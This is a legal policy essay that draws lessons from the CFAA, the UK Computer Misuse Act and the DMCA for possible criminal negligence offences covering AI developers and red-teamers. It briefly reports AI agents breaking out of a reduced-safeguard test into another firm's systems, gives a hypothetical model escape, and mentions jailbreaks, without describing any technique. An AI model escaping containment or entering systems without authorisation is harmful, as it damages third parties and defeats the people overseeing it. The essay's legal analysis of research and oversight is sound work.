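# Lessons from computer crime statutes for criminal duties on AI developers and red-teamers

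## Criminal fault, authorisation, and who could be charged

Computer crime statutes punish people who enter or interfere with other people's computers without permission. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids access to a computer "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase. For much of its history, it also frightened security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that they can be fixed, and whom hardly anybody wanted to punish. Lawmakers and commentators are now proposing a different sort of crime for AI developers who carelessly let their systems cause harm. The CFAA's history is relevant to drafting that crime because much of the work that makes AI systems safer looks, from outside, like the work of an attacker or a careless operator.

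A statute that makes it a crime to carelessly cause serious harm through an AI system could reach two very different people. One is a researcher outside the industry who jailbreaks a chatbot, meaning that she finds wording that gets past its refusals. She publishes the method, and a month later a stranger uses it to commit fraud. The other is an engineer at the company that built a model. He tests it with its safeguards switched off to learn the worst it could do, and it gets out of the test environment and damages another firm's server. Slabe (2026) recounts a similar incident in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test with reduced safeguards.

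A law based on authorisation treats the researcher and the engineer quite differently. The researcher has an account with the company, but its terms of service probably forbid what she did there. The engineer has all the permission his employer can give, but none from the firm whose server the model entered. Under a law based on carelessness, permission may be irrelevant, or may matter only in deciding whether somebody behaved reasonably.

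Three terms describe their work. Red-teaming is attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws. For example, a tester might try to get a bank's chatbot to reveal other customers' balances. Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, as when an engineer gives a model two hundred known software flaws and counts how many it can exploit. Vulnerability disclosure is telling the maker, the authorities or the public about a flaw one has found. The chatbot tester might send the bank the wording that worked, then publish it once the bank has fixed the chatbot.

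### The ladder of fault

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The usual American terms for these states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. Section 2.02 has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no fault, sits below them. The engineer's test shows how they differ. Suppose the offence is causing an AI system to damage someone else's computer, and the model got out through a network connection somebody had left open.

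- He acts purposely if damaging the other firm's server is his "conscious object". He left the connection open so that the model would attack.
- He acts knowingly if he has no wish for the damage but is aware that it is practically certain. The last five runs all ended in a break-in, and he starts a sixth with nothing changed.
- He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A colleague told him that the connection might be open, and he ran the test anyway because a deadline was close.
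- He acts negligently if he "should be aware" of such a risk and is not. Nobody warned him, and it never occurred to him to check whether a model with no safeguards could reach the internet.
- Under strict liability he is guilty even if he checked the connection twice, hired an outside firm to check it again, and the model escaped through a flaw that nobody knew of.

Recklessness and negligence both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Recklessness also requires that the engineer saw the risk, while negligence applies when the engineer did not. Both definitions tell the court to consider the "nature and purpose" of the conduct, so it can take a research purpose into account. A risk taken to find a dangerous flaw may be justifiable even if the same risk taken for amusement would not be.

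The room for judgment in a recklessness standard matters most to the outside researcher. She published the jailbreak knowing what it did, so she can hardly deny that she was aware of the risk. Her defence would rest almost entirely on whether the risk was justifiable and whether publishing was a gross departure from what law-abiding people in her position do. A jury would decide both questions after the harm had happened.

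Under the Code, if a statute names no fault level, the prosecution must show at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants negligence to be enough has to say so. If the statute does name a level, that level applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. In a negligence crime about unauthorised access, for example, gross carelessness about whether one had permission would be enough. Proof of a higher fault level always satisfies a lower one, and not knowing that the conduct was a crime is ordinarily no defence. Congress never adopted the Code, so it would need to write these rules into a federal AI offence or leave them to judges.

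### Criminal and civil negligence

Criminal negligence requires much more than the civil negligence people ordinarily sue over after an accident. The introduction to *People v. Cabrera* in H2O, a free online law casebook, describes it as carelessness with a "plus factor". In the *Model Penal Code*, the word "gross" expresses this extra requirement. If the engineer goes through a list of forty network settings before the test and misreads one, the damaged firm may well win a civil claim. A prosecutor would have an arguable case for criminal negligence if he had made no checks at all before running an unrestricted model on a networked machine.

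The standard of proof also differs. A civil claimant must show that her account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* include the required state of mind in what the prosecutor must prove. Together, the two differences protect people who make ordinary mistakes. But that protection depends on how clearly the jury understands what reasonable care looks like, and there may be little agreement about that for a practice only a few years old.

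According to H2O, few major crimes require only negligence for their central element, and homicide is the main exception. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, argues for keeping negligence as a level of criminal fault because the prospect of punishment gives people a motive to think before they act. The same passage concedes that negligence should not generally be enough for specific crimes. A crime of negligent AI development would therefore be unusual, and its defenders would have to explain why negligence should be enough for it, as it is for homicide.

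### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind, so the law must attribute someone else's intent to it. American federal law can use the intent of almost any employee or agent, under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* give two conditions: the employee or agent acted within the scope of his duties, and he intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. A company can be guilty even if its policy prohibited what he did. In one case the guidance cites, a firm argued that its employee had acted only out of personal ambition. The court upheld the conviction because his advancement depended on the firm's doing well.

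The doctrine goes back to *New York Central R. R. v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court rejected the railroad's argument that convicting it meant punishing the innocent for the guilty. Smith (2022) calls the ruling "remarkably unreasoned", since the Court in effect applied a rule from accident law to crime. Dervan (2011) objects that the test is so easily met that one low-level, rogue employee can make a corporation a criminal. If the doctrine were combined with a negligence offence, a developer would be guilty if one engineer was grossly careless for a single afternoon, however good its precautions were everywhere else.

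English law long went to the opposite extreme. Under a common-law test that the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* traces to a 1972 case about Tesco supermarkets, a company was guilty of a crime requiring a guilty mind only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which was almost impossible to prove in a large organisation. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force across the United Kingdom since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. The engineer would probably not qualify, but the head of the company's whole testing programme might.

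Good precautions are no defence under section 250, according to Hargreaves (2026) in *Section 250*. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that a strong compliance programme will count only when prosecutors weigh whether a case is in the public interest. The section's practical effect is uncertain. An earlier version, for economic crimes only, took effect in December 2023, and prosecutors had brought no cases under it by July 2026.

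Britain also has failure-to-prevent offences. If somebody acting for an organisation commits a listed crime, the organisation is guilty of a separate offence of failing to prevent it, unless it proves that it took adequate or reasonable precautions. The Crown Prosecution Service lists three areas: bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, for large organisations since September 2025, fraud.

All of these routes require a human offender, which leaves a gap when the software broke in and nobody at the company committed the underlying crime. Slabe describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to fill it by treating a firm's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of the firm's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. A negligence offence fills the gap differently, by criminalising the human carelessness that allowed the software to break in.

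### When the boss is guilty too

Under the responsible corporate officer rule, managers can be guilty of offences committed by their subordinates. The rule began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). A Buffalo company had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that food and drug law may put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The majority refused to say which employees stand in such a relation and left that to "the good sense of prosecutors", judges and juries. Justice Murphy, dissenting, saw no evidence of personal guilt and thought Congress should have to say plainly whom it meant to punish.

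*United States v. Park* (1975) put some limits on the rule. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He testified that he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. Prosecutors answered with a letter in which the Food and Drug Administration had warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia the year before. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. The Court upheld the verdict and said that officers have a duty to find and correct violations and, primarily, to put measures in place that prevent them. But because the law does not require the impossible, an officer may claim that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. Once he offers some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was not.

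Justice Stewart agreed with the majority's standard, which he called "the language of negligence", but dissented because the jury had been given a much vaguer one. His description seems right, though the standard is a demanding form of negligence, requiring "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". Both cases interpret one food and drug statute, whose maximum penalty for a first offence was then a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. They do not bind anyone writing an AI law, but a legislature could copy the rule. The head of an AI laboratory would then be criminally liable for an open network connection he had never heard of, provided he had the power to prevent it.

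### Four ways to spare researchers

A legislature that wants to create the offence without exposing honest testers to prosecution can define it more narrowly, for example by requiring recklessness instead of negligence. It can also exempt certain conduct from the offence, or create an affirmative defence, a ground for acquittal that the accused must raise and usually prove. Alternatively, prosecutors can adopt a charging policy that sets out when to bring a charge. Outside researchers would still face some risk under each of these options.

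| Protection | Arrest | Legal costs | Civil suits | State prosecutors (if the law is federal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrower offence | Possible if police read the facts differently | Lower, unless the facts are in dispute | Fewer, if the civil claim uses the same definition | Can still use state law |
| Exemption | Less likely if the wording is clear | Depends on how easily she can show that she met the conditions | Continue, unless the exemption covers them | Can still use state law |
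| Affirmative defence | Likely to come before anyone hears the defence | High, since the defence may have to wait for trial | Continue, unless the defence covers them | Can still use state law |
| Charging policy | Less likely while the policy lasts | Low if prosecutors follow it | Continue | Can ignore it |

Congress could close the last column by overriding state law expressly, but it would have to choose to.

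The protection a good-faith rule gives a researcher depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the offence requires bad faith, the prosecutor has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, so unclear evidence helps the researcher. If good faith is an affirmative defence, she may have to prove it herself, and unclear evidence can lead to her conviction. The food and drug statute in *Dotterweich* had a defence of this sort, which protected a dealer from the penalties if he "establishes" that his supplier signed a guarantee of the goods. Such a defence works well for someone who can get a document in advance, but a researcher who tests a company's product without being asked usually has nothing comparable to show.

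A charging policy is the quickest protection to create and the easiest to lose. The Department of Justice's guidance on companies states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and it leaves prosecutors "substantial latitude" over whom to charge. The *Model Penal Code* excuses a person who proves that she reasonably relied on an official interpretation of the law that later turned out to be wrong. This defence would probably not cover reliance on a charging policy, because the policy tells prosecutors when to hold back and does not interpret what the statute forbids. Osborne Clarke make a similar complaint about section 250, finding limited comfort in protection that depends on how aggressively prosecutors use their powers.

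There is a separate dispute over who deserves the protection. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) how liability rules could avoid stifling genuine research on AI. A number of commenters wanted a safe harbour, a promise of no liability on stated conditions, for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith. Some doubted that AI companies should have one for harms connected with their systems. If a legislature drew the line there, an AI company's engineer would have to rely on the fault standard alone, even if the engineer's test had the same purpose as a protected outside researcher's.

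## How computer crime laws came to be written so broadly, 1984 to 2007

Legislators wrote the first computer crime laws because older crimes didn't fit. Courts struggled to call copying a file theft, since the owner still had the file. Florida passed the first American statute in 1978, and Vermont was the last state to pass one, in 1999 (Kerr 2003, *Cybercrime's Scope*). Britain had the same problem. In 1988 its highest court ruled that two men who had entered a message service with somebody else's password were not guilty of forgery, the offence prosecutors had charged. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

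Legislators were also frightened. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by breaking into a military computer. President Reagan watched it and asked his advisers whether this could happen. Berris (2020), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, notes that people sometimes trace the CFAA to that conversation, though Congress had taken an interest in computer crime since the 1970s. Senators worried more about a real case from the same year, in which adolescents known as the 414 Gang broke into a New York cancer hospital's computer and reached the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) pointed out that nobody lost money but that the intruders could have altered patients' doses.

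### From three offences to almost every computer

The 1984 federal law was narrow. It covered obtaining national security secrets or financial records, and trespassing in government computers. In 1986 Congress added computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords, but the Senate Judiciary Committee rejected suggestions to write as sweeping a statute as possible. It wanted federal law to apply only to computers of the government and certain financial institutions, and to crimes that crossed state lines.

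The committee also raised the fault level for several offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files. Anyone who got in by mistake would still commit a crime if they did not leave at once. Government employees who looked at the wrong files in their own department would face discipline instead of prosecution under the trespass offence, partly because two senators were worried about whistleblowers.

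The Act became too broad mostly through later amendments, each of which closed a gap that somebody had found. By 1996 there were several such gaps. Most of the Act did not cover a hacker who attacked computers in his own state. A 1994 amendment had accidentally removed some government and bank computers' protection against damage. Intruders also came from abroad. A young man in Buenos Aires had used Harvard's machines to break into other systems, including those of the Defense Department and NASA. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), proposed a new term, "protected computer", which covered any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Courts have since held that this includes any computer connected to the internet.

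The 1996 amendments also extended the offence from financial records to any information, provided that the intruder's communication crossed a state or national border. *CFAA Background*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), calls this a dramatic expansion because "obtaining" information includes simply reading it. Protecting privacy was a sensible aim, and a thief of medical records may only read them, but a person reading a public web page also obtains information from a protected computer.

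Congress extended the term "protected computer" in 2001 to computers abroad that affect American commerce. In 2008 it extended the term to any computer "affecting" interstate commerce and dropped the requirement of an interstate communication. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Kerr (*Written Statement of Orin S. Kerr*, 2013) concluded that every computer now appeared to count, and the definition might plausibly reach some toasters and coffeemakers.

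### Why nobody defined authorisation

Once nearly every computer was protected and nearly any use of one obtained information, criminal liability depended on the words "without authorization". Congress never defined them. In 2001 a federal appeals court suggested that Congress may have assumed "that the words speak for themselves". Kerr quotes this remark as a rare sign that judges had noticed the difficulty, and argues that legislatures never recognised it. They were working with a concept from the 1970s, when only a few scientists and engineers used the internet. It is fairly clear who is allowed to use a machine when every user has a password, but much less clear when a website admits everyone and its terms of service forbid certain uses.

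Congress did define a companion phrase, "exceeds authorized access", for people who have some right to use a computer. The 1984 law had covered people who used their access for purposes to which their authorisation did not extend. In 1986 the committee replaced this wording with the shorter phrase to simplify it, and called the definition self-explanatory. Under that definition, a user exceeds authorised access by obtaining or altering information that he is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". As Kerr told Congress, this only restates the problem, because the statute does not define what a user is entitled to.

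Private lawsuits led courts to interpret unauthorised access broadly. Since 1994 the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has let victims sue, and businesses used it against competitors and former employees. In 2000 a federal court in New York held that running a search robot on a company's website against the company's explicit wishes was unauthorised access. Appeals court rulings in 2001 and 2003 suggested that collecting data from a competitor's public site in breach of a contract could exceed authorised access. In 2006 another appeals court decided that an employee lost all authorisation to use his work laptop when he used it disloyally.

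These were civil cases, but courts generally give a statute's words the same meaning in criminal cases. Terms of service that a company's lawyers wrote to protect it from lawsuits could therefore define a federal crime. Kerr gave the example of a website whose only rule is that nobody may visit it, which would make a criminal of anyone who clicked on the link out of curiosity.

He proposed limiting the crime to people who had got past a technical barrier, such as a password gate. He accepted that some people do serious harm while breaking a written rule, but said prosecutors could charge them with whatever crime covers the harm. This seems right for ordinary users. It would protect security researchers less, because they often need to get past a barrier to find out whether it works. The Supreme Court did not take up the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" until *Van Buren v. United States*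 in 2021.

### An experiment that got out of control

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor network security was. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Second Circuit described the facts and ruled on his appeal against conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

Morris designed the worm to enter computers in four ways: through an error in an email program, through an error in a program for looking up users, through a feature that let computers trust each other, or by guessing passwords. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing anything down, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy before copying itself. An administrator could block the worm by making a clean computer report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh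 time it received that response.

Robert Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. After he released it on 2 November 1988, copies multiplied and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. He and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

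The 1986 Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage or prevents their use, with losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had some support from the Senate report, which said the offence was aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and the House report, which called it a "malicious damage" felony. But the judges held that the prosecution did not have to show that he intended any damage, because Congress had changed the wording. The equivalent offence in the 1984 law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, while the 1986 Act kept a fault word only before the access.

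Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send email to the other machines. The court answered that he hadn't used the two programs in any way related to their "intended function", but had found holes in them that gave him access to computers where he had no account. It also held that the trial judge did not need to define "authorization" for the jury, because the word was in common use and had no technical or ambiguous meaning.

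Morris is a poor example of good-faith research. Nobody had agreed to his experiment, he released the worm from MIT to hide where it came from, and he designed it to be hard to kill. He also knew that multiple copies could crash a machine, so a jury might have convicted him even if the law had required recklessness. He received a moderate sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. But the rulings apply equally to more careful people. Researchers find most security flaws by using programs in ways their makers did not intend, and a researcher who does this on somebody else's server may be liable for damage she tried hard to avoid.

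### Three levels of fault for damage

The 1996 amendments replaced the offence in *Morris* with three offences, which remain in § 1030(a)(5). The clauses and penalties below are from the current U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

| Clause | What the accused must do | Fault required for the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A) | Knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command | Intent | 10 years if a listed harm results; 20 years or life in some cases of serious injury or death |
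| (B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years if a listed harm results |
| (C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorization | None | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers. If none of these harms occurs, the ordinary maximum sentence under (A) and (B) is also one year. Since 2008, clause (C) has required financial loss as well as damage.

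Clause (A) applies to everyone, including an employee with full access to the system. The other two apply only to people who deliberately entered without authorisation. An insider who carelessly wipes his employer's database therefore commits none of these offences, while an intruder who wipes it by accident is guilty under (C). The Senate Judiciary Committee explained the difference by saying that "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". It argued that otherwise hackers could break in knowing that any damage they caused, however great, would be no crime unless it was intentional or reckless.

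That is a reasonable argument for strict liability, but it depends on an earlier deliberate wrong. An engineer at an AI company whose model escapes from a test has committed no such wrong, because he did not intend to enter anyone else's computer. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert about that summer's test escapes, argue that clause (B) could still apply if a company disabled a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. They cite *Morris*, where the program also spread without further direction from its creator.

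The comparison is weak on the central point, intent to access. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and was mistaken only about what it would do there, whereas a company that believes its model is confined is mistaken about whether it will enter them at all. Recklessness under clause (B) applies to the damage, not to the access. Prosecutors might have a better case if the company knew that its model was inside another firm's system and let it continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. But if courts read the clause as written, the CFAA does not reach a merely careless developer, and supporters of a new negligence crime would have to justify punishing carelessness without the trespass that Congress relied on in 1996.

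### The exception for manufacturers

In 2001, Congress protected technology makers from being sued under the CFAA for negligence. Section 814(e) of the USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October that year, added a sentence to § 1030(g), the part of the CFAA that lets victims sue. The sentence, which is still in force, bars any action under that subsection for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware".

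The provision does not stop a customer from suing under state negligence or product liability law, and it does not mention prosecution. But it meant that a company that sold software with an obvious hole owed nothing under the CFAA to customers whom criminals attacked through it, even though a researcher who entered a customer's system through the same hole, to prove that it was there, could be sued under the Act.

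The 2001 amendments also made such a suit easier to bring by defining "loss" to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. If a researcher gets into a company's server without permission, changes nothing and reports the flaw, the company may spend $5,000 on consultants to check what she did. That expense can meet the threshold for suing her.

Cohen and colleagues see subsection (g) as a possible route to damages for firms that an escaped AI model has hacked. They do not discuss its bar on negligent design claims. A defendant would surely invoke that bar, arguing that a model that broke out of its test environment was at worst badly designed software. The firms might reply that they were suing over how the defendant ran the test.

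### Laws against hacking tools

To prevent break-ins, legislators also targeted the tools and information that make them possible. The CFAA's password offence, added in 1986, was an early and fairly careful example. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted "password" to include longer explanations of how to get into other people's computers. A published account of a security flaw could fit that description, but the offence requires an intent to defraud, so a person who publishes a flaw to get it fixed does not commit it.

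European law went further. The Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that countries signed in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to criminalise hacking and related conduct. Article 6 extends this to making, selling, distributing or obtaining a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing those crimes, if the person acts intentionally and without right. This offence was hard to draft because attackers and defenders use much the same software. A port scanner, for instance, lists the open entry points to a network, which helps both attackers who want to get in and administrators who want to close them. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise, because an offence limited to programs made exclusively for crime would have been almost impossible to prove, while one covering every program that a criminal might use would have banned ordinary security tools.

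Article 6 also excludes liability where the purpose is not to commit one of the crimes, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This protects a firm that a bank has hired to attack its network. An independent researcher has weaker protection. She can argue that her purpose was also innocent, since authorised testing is only an example, but testing the bank's live system without permission may itself be one of the crimes.

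Some of the treaty's careful wording disappeared when countries put it into their own law. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to supply any "article", including a program or data, believing that it is *likely* to be used in a computer misuse offence. The article doesn't have to be designed for crime, and the section contains no exception for testing. Somebody who posts a free password-cracking program knows that a few of the people downloading it will be criminals. Whether that makes criminal use "likely" depends on whether one considers each copy separately or all of them together. The Crown Prosecution Service addresses this in guidance that tells prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes. The guidance helps, but it is a charging policy and doesn't narrow the offence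 itself.

Germany's § 202c, in force since August 2007, punished anyone who prepared a data crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose "purpose" was to commit it. The original maximum sentence was one year in prison. A program has no purposes apart from those of the people who write and use it, and the German legislature left out the treaty's express exception for testing. A security company's manager, a university teacher and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the section threatened their ordinary work.

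In May 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible, but its reasoning largely gave them what they wanted. It held that the section covers a program only if somebody developed or altered it intending it to be used for crime, and that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing. Being suitable for crime isn't enough, so dual-use tools fall outside the section. Testers may also lawfully obtain real malware for an authorised test, because they are not preparing an offence. The reading is sensible and reasonably clear, but it came almost two years after the law took effect, and a legislature could have written it into the section at the start.

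### Exceptions that few researchers could use

Film, music and software companies wanted the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 to protect the digital locks that prevent copying. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and restricts the tools for doing so. Since software is a copyrighted work, the section covers locks on the code inside a phone, a car or a voting machine. A person can violate it on a device she owns, without copying anything unlawfully. Most violations lead only to civil claims, but a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

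Congress foresaw that researchers would need to break digital locks and wrote exceptions for them. Subsection (j), on security testing, allows a person to test a computer in good faith if its owner or operator authorises it. A court must consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether she handled them in a way that did not help anyone break the law. A researcher who plans to warn the public about a flaw the developer refuses to fix can't be confident that the exception covers her.

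Subsection (g), on encryption research, covers a smaller field. The researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court then considers whether she is studying or employed in the field or has suitable training, and whether she tells the copyright owner what she found. A self-taught programmer with no employer is therefore at a disadvantage. A third exception, for reverse engineering, applies to making programs work together, so it rarely helps someone looking for flaws.

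Both research exceptions also require that the work break no other law, and both name the CFAA. A researcher therefore had to know what "without authorization" meant in the CFAA to know whether the DMCA protected her, and the courts disagreed about its meaning. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, but security researchers did not get a broad one until 2015.

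### Four drafting faults

These laws share four faults that the drafters of an AI offence could easily repeat:

- The conduct element was vague. Raising the fault level did not cure this, because a person can enter a computer quite intentionally and still not know whether the law regards her access as authorised. An offence of "unsafe" AI testing would have the same defect if the statute did not describe safe testing.
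- Private terms could decide what was criminal. If an AI offence depended on "unauthorised" use of a model, the developer's usage policy could make a criminal of the researcher who jailbreaks it, even though the developer may be the party her findings embarrass.
- The offences against tools covered dual-use software. A set of prompts that defeats a chatbot's safeguards is just as hard to classify as a port scanner, since a tester and a fraudster would use the same words.
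- The exceptions were too narrow to use. They depended on permission from companies that had reasons to refuse it, on credentials that many good researchers lacked, and on compliance with another statute that nobody could interpret with confidence.

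## How the laws deterred security researchers, 1995 to 2020

Critics of the hacking laws argued that the statutes were so broad that security researchers dropped projects, kept quiet about flaws or avoided whole kinds of product because they feared legal trouble. Lawyers call this loss of lawful and useful work a chilling effect. It is hard to prove because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. The evidence consists of some well-known cases in which people got into trouble, and a few surveys and interview studies in which researchers reported what they had given up.

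The threats in these cases came from prosecutors, company lawyers, civil claimants and a county sheriff. Reforming the CFAA would have removed only some of those threats.

### Prosecutions

Bret McDanel ran security at Tornado Development, a California company whose customers read their email through a website. He complained about a flaw that could let customers read each other's messages, then left in 2000. Eight months later he found that the company had not fixed the flaw and had no plans to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Convicted Man Is No Hacker* (2003). He sent the customers emails, 5,600 according to OODA Loop, directing them to a web page with the details. Tornado fixed the flaw, and McDanel thought the matter was over until the FBI visited him.

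Prosecutors charged McDanel under the CFAA, which forbids impairing the "integrity" of a computer system. They persuaded a federal judge, sitting without a jury, that he had impaired it simply by telling people how somebody could compromise Tornado's software. He spent 16 months in custody before and during the trial, having broken his bail terms by using a computer to look for work. In October 2003 the government told the appeals court that the conviction was a mistake, because releasing information about a flaw "did not by itself" impair a system's integrity. The Ninth Circuit then reversed it, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *McDanel Decision* (2004) records. By then his fiancée had left him, and the only work he had found was as a ski instructor, for $80 a week.

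McDanel acted aggressively, sending more than six emails a second in short bursts and publishing details of a flaw that could still be exploited. But the prosecution's theory required little more than an accurate warning, so it would have covered a more careful person too.

In England, computer consultant Daniel Cuthbert gave £30 to an appeal for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami on New Year's Eve 2004. Out-Law's *'Regrettable' conviction under Computer Misuse Act* reports that he became worried when the website sent no confirmation. He tested the site's security, which his lawyer called "nudging the door". The judge convicted him in October 2005 "with some considerable regret", according to *Tsunami hacker convicted* (Oates, 2005), and ordered him to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs.

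iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction* quotes the judge as saying that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence". That seems a correct reading of the Computer Misuse Act, under which guilt depends on whether the accused knew that he had no authority, whatever his motive. A sympathetic judge could reduce the fine but could not acquit. The conviction also forced Cuthbert to change career, as CGISecurity's *DEC 'hacker' questions McKinnon political bandwagon* (2009) recounts, which was a far heavier penalty than the £1,000 he had to pay. The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005) warned that the police would find it harder to catch computer criminals if security professionals no longer trusted them.

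Andrew Auernheimer, a well-known internet troll, was a less sympathetic defendant. In 2010 an associate discovered that AT&T's website would show an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the right identification number. The associate wrote a program that tried numbers in bulk and collected about 114,000 addresses, which Auernheimer gave to a journalist. A few dozen addresses would have been enough to prove the flaw. A jury in New Jersey convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

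His appeal brief in *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer* disputed that AT&T's mailing costs amounted to a $73,000 loss. It also argued that New Jersey was the wrong place for the trial, because AT&T had no computers there and no data had passed through the state. In April 2014 the Third Circuit reversed the conviction solely because the trial had been held in the wrong place. It did not decide whether typing numbers into a public website could be unauthorised access, the question researchers needed answered.

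The prosecution of Aaron Swartz did the most to move reformers, though it did not concern security research. Swartz had downloaded millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Federal prosecutors charged him with several felonies, some under the CFAA, and he killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial. That June, two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ron Wyden, proposed "Aaron's Law" to narrow the CFAA. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2013) put Lofgren and Wyden's article about the bill before the court in Auernheimer's appeal.

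### Letters and lawsuits

A company's lawyers may send a researcher a cease-and-desist letter even if no prosecutor ever contacts her. In a guide for researchers, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) describes these letters as a common form of legal threat.

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a recording industry project, challenged the public to break several technologies for protecting music. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his team did so. They turned down the prize money, which came with a duty of secrecy, and wrote a paper for an academic workshop. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, accepted that the team seemed to want to do scientific research, but warned that publication would break the challenge's click-through agreement and expose them to legal action under the DMCA, the law against breaking digital locks. He asked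 them to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

Oppenheim sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, the workshop's programme chair and the Navy captain who commanded the chair's laboratory. Each of them could have put pressure on Felten and had less reason than he did to want the paper published, and the team withdrew it.

With help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, they then asked a federal court to declare their right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation that August, and the government told the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying such technologies. The judge dismissed the case in November 2001. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team would have preferred an enforceable ruling but decided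 to accept both assurances. The team could publish, but without a ruling, the next researcher to receive such a letter could cite only those assurances.

Michael Lynn faced opposition from both his employer, Internet Security Systems (ISS), and Cisco, whose routers he had studied. He had found a way to take full control of the routers, which handled nearly all internet traffic, and was due to describe it in July 2005 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cisco persuaded ISS to cancel the talk, and Cisco employees tore his paper out of every printed copy of the proceedings, according to Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap*. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Schneier's *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (2005) reports that he ended it by asking whether anyone could give him a job.

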